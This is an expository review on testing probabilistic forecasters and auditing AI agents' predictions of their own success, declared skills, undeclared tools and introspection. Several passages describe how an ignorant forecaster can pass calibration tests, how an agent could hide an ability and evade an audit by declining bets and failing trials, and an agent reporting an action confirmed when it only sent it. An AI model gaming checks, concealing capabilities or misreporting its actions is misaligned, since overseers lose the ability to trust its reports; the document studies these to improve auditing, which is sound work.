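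But an error of 0.21 doesn't by itself show ignorance. If the seal made no difference and valve A worked 70% of the time on every leak, no honest forecaster could expect a lower error. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster when nobody knows how predictable the events are.

An observer can also check calibration on selected days. Suppose the results run 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeat. A constant forecast of 0.5 passes on all days together, on odd days and on even days. It fails on days that follow two zeros, because the next result is always 1. But adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra recount a proof that a single forecasting scheme can eventually satisfy every check a computer could carry out, whatever the results are.

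### Becoming calibrated without knowledge

The weakest tests are easy to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider one that compares the average forecast with the overall success rate. Their strategy for passing it amounts to forecasting 0.5 for the first leak, then 1 after each success and 0 after each failure. After 100 leaks, the average forecast is always within 0.005 of the success rate.

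This forecaster would fail a calibration test, because only about 70% of the leaks it called certain to stop would stop. A forecaster has to randomise its forecasts to pass that test on every possible sequence of outcomes.

The mathematics treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called "nature", which decides the results. A strategy that works against a hostile opponent works on any sequence of results, including those from a pump, which isn't hostile. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, nature can make the leak stop whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and continue otherwise, so the forecasts are badly wrong every time. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising, for example by tossing a coin to choose between 0.3 and 0.6. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that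 this guarantee holds only if nature chooses the result before seeing the forecast.

The proof starts with the case where nature has to reveal its plan, including any random choices but not their outcomes. The forecaster can then work out the probability that the next leak will stop and round it to, say, the nearest 0.01. Over many leaks, these forecasts will be close to calibrated. The minimax theorem covers finite games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each side can guarantee the same average result whether or not it has to reveal its randomised strategy first. So some random forecasting strategy must do equally well without knowing nature's plan.

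This calibration takes many forecasts. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that the calibration error of the best randomised strategies generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

### The general theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result far beyond calibration. Call an assignment of probabilities to every possible sequence of results a law. The theorem has these premises:

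1. The test passes or fails the forecaster after a finite number of results.
2. Whatever the true law is, the test passes a forecaster who reports it with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. The forecaster knows the test, can randomise and has unlimited computing power.

If a test passes informed forecasters with probability at least 1 − ε, say 95%, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the true law can also pass it with at least that probability, whatever the results turn out to be.

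The proof uses another game, in which the forecaster wins by passing the test:

1. Nature goes first and reveals its strategy, which may be a lottery over laws.
2. A lottery over laws is itself a law. If nature tosses a coin to decide whether valve A will work 90% or 50% of the time, every sequence of results still has a definite probability.
3. The forecaster announces that combined law. It is the truth, so the test passes the forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε.
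4. By a version of the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well by randomising without seeing nature's strategy.
5. This works against every law, including those that make one particular sequence certain, so it works on every sequence.

Step 3 relies on the second premise, and step 4 can use the minimax theorem because the deadline is finite. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a random choice among good tests is itself a good test.

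The theorem guarantees only that a winning strategy exists, but sometimes the strategy is simple. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that passes a forecaster who gave the actual results a higher probability than some benchmark did. Suppose there are ten leaks and the benchmark is a fair coin, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability and give each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so its chance of passing is 99.9%.

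Waiting longer doesn't help an observer who sees only the forecasts made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can still pass a test with no time limit. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) proves the same for every "Borel" test of forecasts against results, a class that includes practically any test someone could write down.

The result changes if the forecaster must also say what it would have predicted after events that didn't happen. Dekel and Feinberg showed that tests using these extra forecasts can expose ignorant forecasters. But these tests either need an infinite record or have no fixed limit on how long they take to reject an ignorant forecaster. If the test has a fixed deadline, Sandroni's result still applies, even if the observer has the forecaster's complete theory.

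Olszewski and Peski's *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* shows that a suitable contract can often protect an operator who only wants good decisions from an ignorant forecaster. The contract dismisses a forecaster whose advice does worse than the default action. It does this without identifying whether the forecaster is ignorant, so it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know what the agent knew.

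### Comparing forecasters

The theorem concerns a forecaster tested alone. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a way to test several together by checking calibration for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on days when another says 30%, at least one of them will fail, because the event can't happen on both 40% and 30% of those days.

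Comparing the two pump forecasters shows the flaw in always saying 0.7, because the valve stops 90% of the leaks for which the other forecaster says 0.9. Their likelihoods support the same conclusion. Suppose 100 leaks divide evenly between new and worn seals, and the valve stops 45 of the leaks with new seals and 25 of those with worn seals. The forecaster that checks the seal, and says 0.9 for new seals and 0.5 for worn ones, gave this record a probability about 26,000 times higher than the forecaster that always says 0.7.

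*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a test of this general kind can identify which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired degree of reliability and within a fixed time. It also explains that the earlier proof fails here because of step 3, where an ignorant forecaster could safely announce the average of the laws nature might have drawn. That strategy is no longer safe against a rival who knows which law nature drew.

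A test that compares forecasters requires at least one of them to be informed. Foster and Vohra recount a result that if none is, they can still independently produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify the informed one. They also note that a forecaster who knows its rival's method and the rule for comparing them is effectively facing a known test, so the original theorem applies again. This is especially concerning for two copies of one model, which can probably predict each other well. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that two ignorant forecasters almost never both pass, but an informed forecaster sometimes fails it.

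### Restricting the possible laws

An observer may have good reason to think that valve A has the same chance of working at every leak, even without knowing what that chance is. The forecaster then has to name a single success rate, which rules out tricks such as leaving out one sequence at random.

Pomatto proves that a set of laws is testable exactly when some weighted average of them makes predictions very different from those of each law in the set. Fixed success rates meet this condition. An average that weights all rates from 0 to 1 equally gives each possible number of successes in 100 leaks the same probability, 1/101, while no single rate spreads its predictions so evenly.

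The forecaster names a rate and passes if that rate gives the actual total a probability above 1/101. If the true rate is 0.7, a forecaster that names 0.7 passes when between 61 and 79 of the 100 leaks stop, which happens 96% of the time. Whatever rate an ignorant forecaster names, it passes on at most 21 of the 101 possible totals, so for some true rate its chance of passing is no more than about 21%. With 10,000 leaks, this limit falls to about 3%.

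Pomatto also shows that Markov processes, in which the chances at each step depend only on the previous result, are testable. Some narrower sets aren't testable, such as a set of laws that all stay close to one baseline, because averages of those laws stay close to it too. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) presents a test for a broad class of laws that a forecaster can learn from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies.

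The observer's restriction may be false. For example, if valve A is wearing out, an agent that knows this will forecast a falling success rate, and a test that allows only fixed rates will reject the agent even though its forecast is correct.

Olszewski and Sandroni raise a different objection: a tester who knows the rate is fixed can learn it from the data without a forecaster. This matters to an economist who is paying for advice, but much less to someone studying an AI agent, because measuring the valve's success rate doesn't show whether the agent knew it.

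### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

The strategies in Sandroni's theorem may require enormous computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, design a test that exploits this. The test treats the results, a string of 0s and 1s, as a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. It fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, given the number, assigned them a probability below ε.

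An informed forecaster rarely fails, because if the true probability of the correct factors is below ε, they rarely appear. But an ignorant forecaster must pass even when the correct factors always appear, so its forecasts must give them a reasonable chance for any number. Anyone could then factor the number by repeatedly sampling from those forecasts. No known method can factor large numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer, and much cryptography depends on this.

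The test works because the results encode a hard problem, but pump leaks normally don't encode one. Weaker tests remain easy to game, and *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for every calibration test, researchers have devised an efficient algorithm that passes it. A simulated world doesn't necessarily help either. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass prove an incompleteness theorem about forecast tests when an efficient algorithm generates the results.

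### Testing an AI agent

In these theorems, a forecaster watches one long history. An observer with a copy of an AI agent and a training setup can do much more, and each extra ability weakens a different premise of the theorems.

Resetting the rig to the same state before every trial restricts the probability laws that could govern the outcomes. If the resets are complete and each trial gets fresh randomness, valve A has the same chance of success every time, and Pomatto's test for fixed rates applies. Foster and Vohra remark in a footnote that independent redraws leave the problem unchanged, because they can be joined into a single sequence. This holds if the test must allow for every possible law of the joined sequence, but an observer who controls the resets can rule most of them out. A thousand trials will usually measure the valve's success rate to within about 0.03. In a simulator with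 known rules, the observer can often calculate the true probability and compare the agent's forecast with it.

The observer can also erase the agent's memory between trials. Strategies for becoming calibrated depend on past results, so an agent that has no record of them can't use those strategies. The reset also separates what the agent knew beforehand from what it learned during the test. Without it, an agent that knew nothing at first could work out the 0.7 from the first few dozen leaks and forecast well from then on.

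An observer who runs many copies of the agent can see what it would forecast after histories that never happened, such as five failures in a row. Dekel and Feinberg's test needs these forecasts, but it also needs an unlimited record, which copies can't supply. Copies may also reveal that the agent is randomising its forecasts. If ten copies with identical information give ten very different figures for valve A, the agent probably has no settled estimate.

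Agreement between copies is weaker evidence. The strategies in the theorem can do all their randomising by picking one complete theory at random at the start. If training had a similar effect, every copy would repeat the same arbitrary forecasts. But the observer could then read those forecasts in advance and look for situations where they seem wrong, which breaks the theorem's condition that the forecasts are hidden from nature. The observer still has to run new trials in those situations, because even an informed agent would fail if the results were chosen to contradict its forecasts.

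An evaluator who chooses the questions can make luck a less plausible explanation for accurate forecasts. An agent that guesses a probability at random has at most about a 1 in 10 chance of being within 0.05 of the right answer, so its chance of being that close on all of ten unrelated questions is at most about 1 in 10 billion. The right answers should also differ widely, because if every true probability is close to 0.7, an agent that always says 0.7 will look well informed.

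Two agents can still agree on every question the observer asks and disagree about the next one, so a good result supports claims about similar questions more than claims about different kinds of questions. On a working plant, the observer usually can't reset the pump or rule out gradual wear, so a single record of forecasts remains open to the original objection. Even on the rig, accurate answers don't show how the agent arrived at them. It may have worked them out from how the pump behaves, or its training data may have included the results of the same tests.

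## Auditing what agents say they can do

An auditor can ask the pump agent about itself as well as about the valves. If the agent says it can replace a gauge, it is predicting an outcome, and the auditor can check by having it replace one. A list of its tools is a claim about its options, which is harder to check because an option can exist without anyone ever using it.

### Asking, running and comparing

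An audit of predicted success goes as follows:

1. Choose tasks with a clear test of success, ranging from easy to very hard for the agent.
2. Give a fresh copy of the agent each task description and ask for its probability of success, without letting it start.
3. Have another copy attempt the task, several times if possible, with no mention of forecasts.
4. In further runs, ask for a new estimate partway through, and again when the agent has finished but doesn't yet know the result.
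5. Compare the estimates with the results.

The separate copies matter because asking an agent a question can change how it does the task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) moved its questions about running time into separate sessions because making a forecast might change how long an agent works.

Suppose the pump agent's audit covers five jobs:

| Job | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
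| Free the handle of valve A | 0.9 | Success |
| Replace the pressure gauge | 0.8 | Failure |
| Reset the pump controller | 0.7 | Success |
| Reseal the pump | 0.6 | Failure |
| Trace a hidden leak | 0.5 | Failure |

An agent's overconfidence is its average predicted probability of success minus its actual success rate. The agent's forecasts average 0.7 and it succeeds at 40% of its jobs, so its overconfidence is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

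AUROC measures discrimination. The auditor pairs every success with every failure and finds the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. The agent gets five of the six pairs here right. It misses the other because it gave the gauge a higher forecast than the controller. Its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the auditor subtracts 0.3 from every forecast, the overconfidence disappears and the AUROC stays at 0.83. An agent that said 0.4 for every job would have no overconfidence and an AUROC of 0.5. So an auditor can correct a constant exaggeration, but no correction will show which jobs are likely to fail if the forecasts don't contain that information.

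### A dollar for success, a dollar for failure

Barkan and colleagues ran audits of this kind in three settings. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt, and then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the reasoning models so that they could not solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. More capable models were not generally better on either measure, although the Claude models improved with capability.

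In the next experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time. For each contract, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if its code worked and lost it $1 if the code failed. The model could still see earlier contracts and their results. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. One that accepted only the contracts it would complete successfully would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

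Overconfidence is expensive in this setting. Suppose an agent believes its chance of success on each contract is 0.8, when it is really 0.4. It accepts each contract because it expects to earn 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, but its average result is 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20. Over 100 contracts, it expects to earn $60 but loses about $20.

The models differed in how much they learned from failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. But its AUROC hadn't improved, so it earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling which ones it would complete. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time.

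An agent can earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if its forecasts don't change. Suppose it forecasts a 0.9 chance of success for every task it can do and 0.7 for every task it can't. If it accepts any contract with a forecast above 0.5, it takes them all and breaks even. Raising the threshold to 0.8 earns it the full $0.50 per offer, although it is as overconfident as before.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions fitted the forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit w, they looked for the cutoff probability that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A rational agent is indifferent at its cutoff p, so its utility function u satisfies

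p u(w + 1) + (1 − p) u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the cutoff is 0.8 when profit is zero, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −4, so the agent treats losing a dollar as four times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. The models' decisions were approximately rational in the sense that all the models came out as risk averse and always valued a larger profit more than a smaller one.

A cutoff of 0.8 could also come from an agent that has no aversion to risk but says 0.8 when it believes 0.5. This is the old problem of separating belief from desire. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may explain some of the caution. Each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have fitted the decision to the number. The agreement between forecasts and decisions is good evidence that the reported probabilities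 are connected to the decisions, but it doesn't show that they match the beliefs behind those decisions.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per repair, and they estimated their chance of success after each call and again after submitting their work. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

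The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs they would complete and slowly on those they would fail, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

### Judging work in progress

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same optimism on harder software tasks. An agent attempted each of 100 tasks, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success, so the study tested how well a model can judge a copy of itself. One group of estimators saw only the task and the existing code, another saw the work at various stages, and a third reviewed the finished patch.

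| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Overconfidence (points)** | | | |
| Before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Halfway | 28 | 58 | 10 |
| Three-quarters through | 12 | 45 | −10 |
| After the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| After, looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Halfway | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
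| Three-quarters through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's reviewers gave finished patches a 77% chance on average, when 22% of them worked. Before the work began, the average was 99%.

Halfway through a task, Claude is overconfident by just 10 points, but its AUROC is 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguishes patches that will work from those that won't. Its confidence had fallen on nearly every task, whether or not the patch would work. An auditor who looked only at overconfidence might therefore overrate how well Claude judges itself.

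The estimators that saw only the task were slightly better at picking out failures than those that saw the finished patch, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises an estimator's confidence. In one case, the estimator that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a detail it couldn't look up. The patch failed, although the estimator that reviewed it had given it an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound.

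Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. On another task, an ordinary reviewer gave a small change an 85% chance of success, while one looking for bugs found that a later step would discard the new field and gave it 25%. That patch also failed. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount from the ordinary estimates would have had much the same effect. For Gemini and Claude, estimates dropped more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

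One model can give estimates of 85% or 25% for the same patch, depending on the question. An investigator should therefore be wary of treating an estimate obtained later, under different instructions, as what the agent expected at the time.

### What an AUROC can contain

An agent can have a high AUROC without knowing how its own attempt is going. Suppose it makes ten attempts at an easy job and succeeds eight times, then makes ten attempts at a hard job and succeeds twice. It always estimates its chance of success as 0.8 on the easy job and 0.2 on the hard one. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.80, and it is perfectly calibrated. But if the auditor compares only attempts at the same job, the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent can't tell its successful attempts from its failed ones. It knows only which job is harder, as an experienced engineer would.

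In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to estimate, at each step, the probability that it would eventually complete the task. The Brier score was part of the reward. The AUROC over all steps rose from 0.46 to 0.85 on recorded online shopping tasks, and from 0.52 to 0.68 and from 0.58 to 0.72 on two sets of text-based games.

In both sets of games, however, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output outperformed the trained model, scoring 0.79 and 0.86. This is probably because failing attempts run longer, so most late steps belong to failures. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained model still scored 0.63 and 0.68 on the games and 0.81 on shopping, while the untrained model was close to chance. In live trials, the training had mainly taught the model to predict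 which tasks it would fail, and it was worse at predicting which of several attempts at one task would succeed.

### Newer and smaller models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested a more recent frontier model, GLM-5.2, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on two sets of command-line tasks. Each model gave five estimates per task, which the researchers averaged, and made 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

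Some of this difference is arithmetic. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts on the easier set, so it could have been overconfident by at most 27 points. Tmax-9B succeeded in 55%, so its maximum was 45 points. Each model was overconfident by about half of its maximum. As models succeed more often, their measured overconfidence will tend to shrink even if they don't learn anything about their limits.

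GLM-5.2's average squared error on that set was 0.21. Forecasting its overall success rate, 0.73, for every task would have given a slightly lower error of about 0.20. The models saw only the task description and were told nothing about the software that would connect them to the terminal. This missing information may account for part of the error, since Qwen3.5-9B's average score varied from 25% to 43% depending on the software.

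Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how well the newest models predict how long a task will take them. On 222 tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated their running times. In an earlier part of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated by coincidence. Opus and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, close to its forecasts, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and was off by a factor of four. Neither model's forecasts varied much between tasks. When one task took Opus ten times as long as another, its forecast was only about 1.7 times as long.

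The paper also asked agents how long they had just worked. Sol's typical error grew fivefold when the researchers removed the timestamps from the transcripts, so Sol had apparently been using them to work out the answer, as an outsider could.

### Declared skills and tools

Agents increasingly hand work to one another, and they choose partners by reading declarations of what each can do. One widely used format, the agent card, lists an agent's skills with a description and examples of each. The developer usually writes the card, so a false entry doesn't necessarily reflect what the agent believes.

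Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's card against its behaviour. Suppose a card offers only current weather. The auditing software sends the agent three kinds of request: some that fit the card (the weather in Paris), some that clearly don't (arranging a meeting) and some that nearly fit (how much snow fell on Boston last winter). A language model grades each reply. If the auditor can see the agent's logs, the software also records which tools the agent called, and a language model checks whether each tool used for ordinary weather requests matches a declared skill.

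An agent's logs can show behavior that its replies don't. An agent may refuse a request after calling a tool that its card doesn't mention, and an auditor who read only the refusal would give it a full score. Red Hat's software reduces the agent's whole score to zero in that case. The logs can also show that an agent answered a question about today's weather from memory, without calling its weather tool. Red Hat is describing its own product, and it gives no figures for how often the method catches such cases.

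Auditing what an agent says it can do differs from checking whether it picked suitable tools. *AgentAudit* (2026), for instance, compares the tools an agent called with the smallest set the task should need, allowing reasonable extras. An agent could pass that test using tools it had never declared.

Auditors can also compare declared capabilities with code before anything runs. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of instructions, programs and settings for one kind of work. *SkillProbe* (2026) writes D for the set of capabilities described in a skill's documentation and C for the set its code implements. The two sets may match, either may include everything in the other and more, or each may include something the other lacks. If the documentation describes only reading the pressure gauge but the code can also open valves, C contains an option missing from D.

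The capabilities that agent skills declare often differ from their actual ones. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared the two in 49,943 skills from a public registry and found at least one deviation in 80% of the skills. They attributed 81% of the deviations to oversights by developers and the rest to hostile intent.

Researchers disagree about how much undeclared capabilities matter. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills but mostly left out undocumented capabilities, which they considered typically harmless. *SkillProbe* looks for these capabilities and calls them "shadow functions". Fan and colleagues studied whether bad documentation makes agents fail, and omitting a capability seldom does. For someone who needs a complete list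 of an agent's options, though, these omissions are the most important inconsistencies to find.

Fan and colleagues also show that a false declaration doesn't always give an agent a false belief. They examined 441 runs with three models, and the models read the skill's files in 97% of the runs. The models followed an error and failed in 30%, 24% and 12% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resilient, encountered the error and recovered in 56% of the runs where it was exposed to one. An auditor who finds an error in a declaration therefore still has to observe how the agent responds to it.

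### Options that no test uses

Suppose the pump agent declares that it can read the gauge, close the valves and call the engineer. It also has a command, left over from an earlier installation, that flushes the main pipe. The auditor sends 300 requests, checks every tool call against the declaration and finds no discrepancy. The audit can only catch undeclared tools that the agent uses, and the agent never used the flush command.

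If the agent had a 1% chance of using the command on each request, there would be only a 5% chance of never seeing it in 300 requests. So after 300 clean results, the auditor can be fairly confident that the agent uses the command on less than 1% of requests like those in the test. But if the agent would flush the pipe only when valve A jams, and valve A never jams during the audit, the auditor would not see a flush even in 30,000 requests. Red Hat acknowledges part of this problem, noting that its test requests may not exercise every legitimate tool if an agent has dozens.

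A better way to find the command is to list everything the agent's code and permissions allow, including actions it has never taken. This requires more than black-box access and works less well for general-purpose tools. If the agent can run any command on a computer, a complete inventory may contain only one entry, "run a command", which covers reading a file, deleting the logs and flushing the pipe. The agent can then take an undeclared option through a declared tool, and a comparison of tool names will miss it. *SkillProbe* records each capability as a resource and a level of access, which at least separates reading the valve settings from changing them.

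Logs of failed attempts can also help. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of agents' actions. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. The format requires a record even when a safeguard blocks an action or the action fails. If the pump agent tries to flush the pipe and the system refuses, the record shows that the agent tried an option it hadn't declared.

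Mih's format also distinguishes actions the agent sent from actions whose results came back. An effect can be marked "confirmed" only if the record contains a digital fingerprint of the response. This would expose an agent that reported a valve closed when it had only sent the command. But even a complete log of attempts doesn't include options the agent considered and didn't try.

### Unable, unaware or silent

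An auditor who finds the flush command in the code asks the agent whether it can flush the main pipe. It says no. It may lack the ability, perhaps because the command no longer works. It may have the ability without knowing it. Or it may know and not say so. The auditor can tell these cases apart by telling the agent to try and by offering it a bet on the result:

| | When told to try | Offered $1 for success, −$1 for failure |
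|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability and knows it | Fails | Declines |
| Has the ability but doesn't know | Often succeeds | Declines, at least until it has succeeded |
| Knows but doesn't report it | Succeeds, if it cooperates | Accepts, if it wants the money more than silence |

The auditor should again start with an open question about the agent's options. The bet should go to a copy of the agent that hasn't yet tried to flush the pipe, because once an agent has succeeded, its next forecast would reflect what it learned from the audit.

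Repeated success shows that an agent can do a task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't. In the command-line tests, Tmax-9B succeeded in 55% of its attempts on the easier set, yet it solved 84% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Many of its failures were therefore on tasks it could sometimes do. Even 32 straight failures don't prove inability, since an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 32 about 3% of the time.

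Forecasts and bets help to show whether an agent knows what it can do. If it gives itself a 0.1 chance of success, declines the bet and then succeeds in eight trials out of ten, it probably has an ability it was unaware of. If it says 0.1 but accepts the bet, its choice fits a belief of at least 0.5, and the auditor should doubt the report. Agents can also overestimate their abilities. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance on one task and then failed it 32 times out of 32, so it looks much more like an agent that is wrong about its abilities than one that is hiding them.

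An agent may have innocent reasons for not mentioning an ability. It may have thought the question was about its normal duties, or its operator may have told it not to discuss certain tools. An agent that consistently hides an ability is harder to detect, because it will also decline the bet and fail the trial, leaving the same record as an agent without the ability.

An agent may also know about an option, say so when asked and still not use it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests for this with 1,076 tasks. In one condition the agent can't act and has to say whether it needs outside tools. In the other it can act and decides for itself whether to call them. The paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. An agent that scored 0.9 for knowing and 0.3 for acting would get 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

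*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between monitoring and control, two parts of what psychologists call metacognition. A model may detect that its answer is poor but do nothing about it. In a test reported in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent correctly identified 54 of 64 obstacles to its tasks but met the paper's strict standard for dealing with them in only 26 cases.

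## Whether self-reports draw on the agent's own internal states

Suppose the pump agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of freeing the handle of valve A and a 0.5 chance of tracing a hidden leak, and both estimates turn out to be right. It may have drawn on its own internal states, or it may have reasoned, as any engineer would, that handles are easy and hidden leaks are hard. If training had left this agent unusually bad with handles, an estimate based on the engineer's reasoning would be too high for valve A.

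An agent has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn that fact in a way that an outsider with the same public evidence can't. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give an example of a self-report made without privileged access. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

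### Predicting oneself better than a rival can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this idea into a test. If a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, it should predict that behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model has studied many examples of it. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train model 1 to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as "What would be the second character of your response to this prompt?" The correct answers come from running model 1 on the prompt in a separate session.
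2. Train model 2 on the same questions and answers, which are still about model 1.
3. Ask both models about model 1's replies on sets of tasks that neither saw in training.
4. Swap the models and repeat.

The researchers used 30,000 training examples and didn't let the models reason in writing before answering. Accuracy on the new tasks was:

| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
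| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Swapping the models' roles tests whether one of them is simply better at predicting. Each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% with more training examples, so the gap remained. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its behaviour on other prompts, but they did not retrain its predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions depend on whatever produces the behaviour, although the training could have changed the predictions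 and the behaviour separately.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the reply internally and then reading off its second character. That would explain why they failed on longer replies. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of their response. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers. GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

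### Near-twins as rivals

A model could predict its own behaviour better than a very different model can, even without access to its own states, because its training may have shaped both its behaviour and its answers about that behaviour. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore controlled for how similar the models were. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

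They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives to the two sentences:

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The other measure is how strongly the model favours S₁ when asked which sentence is better English. If model A has privileged access, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow those of a very similar model, B.

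A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they had no additional advantage in matching its own. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A simpler experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. The models judged the sentences well whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, so they had evidently understood the questions.

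The two papers are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to report on themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a different setting, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result. It is safer for an auditor to assume that an agent with no training in self-prediction knows no more about itself than a similar model would know about it, unless a test shows otherwise.

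### Guessing one's own temperature

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker standard. A model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and a causal process links that state to the description. In their example, a Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants, then correctly judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low.

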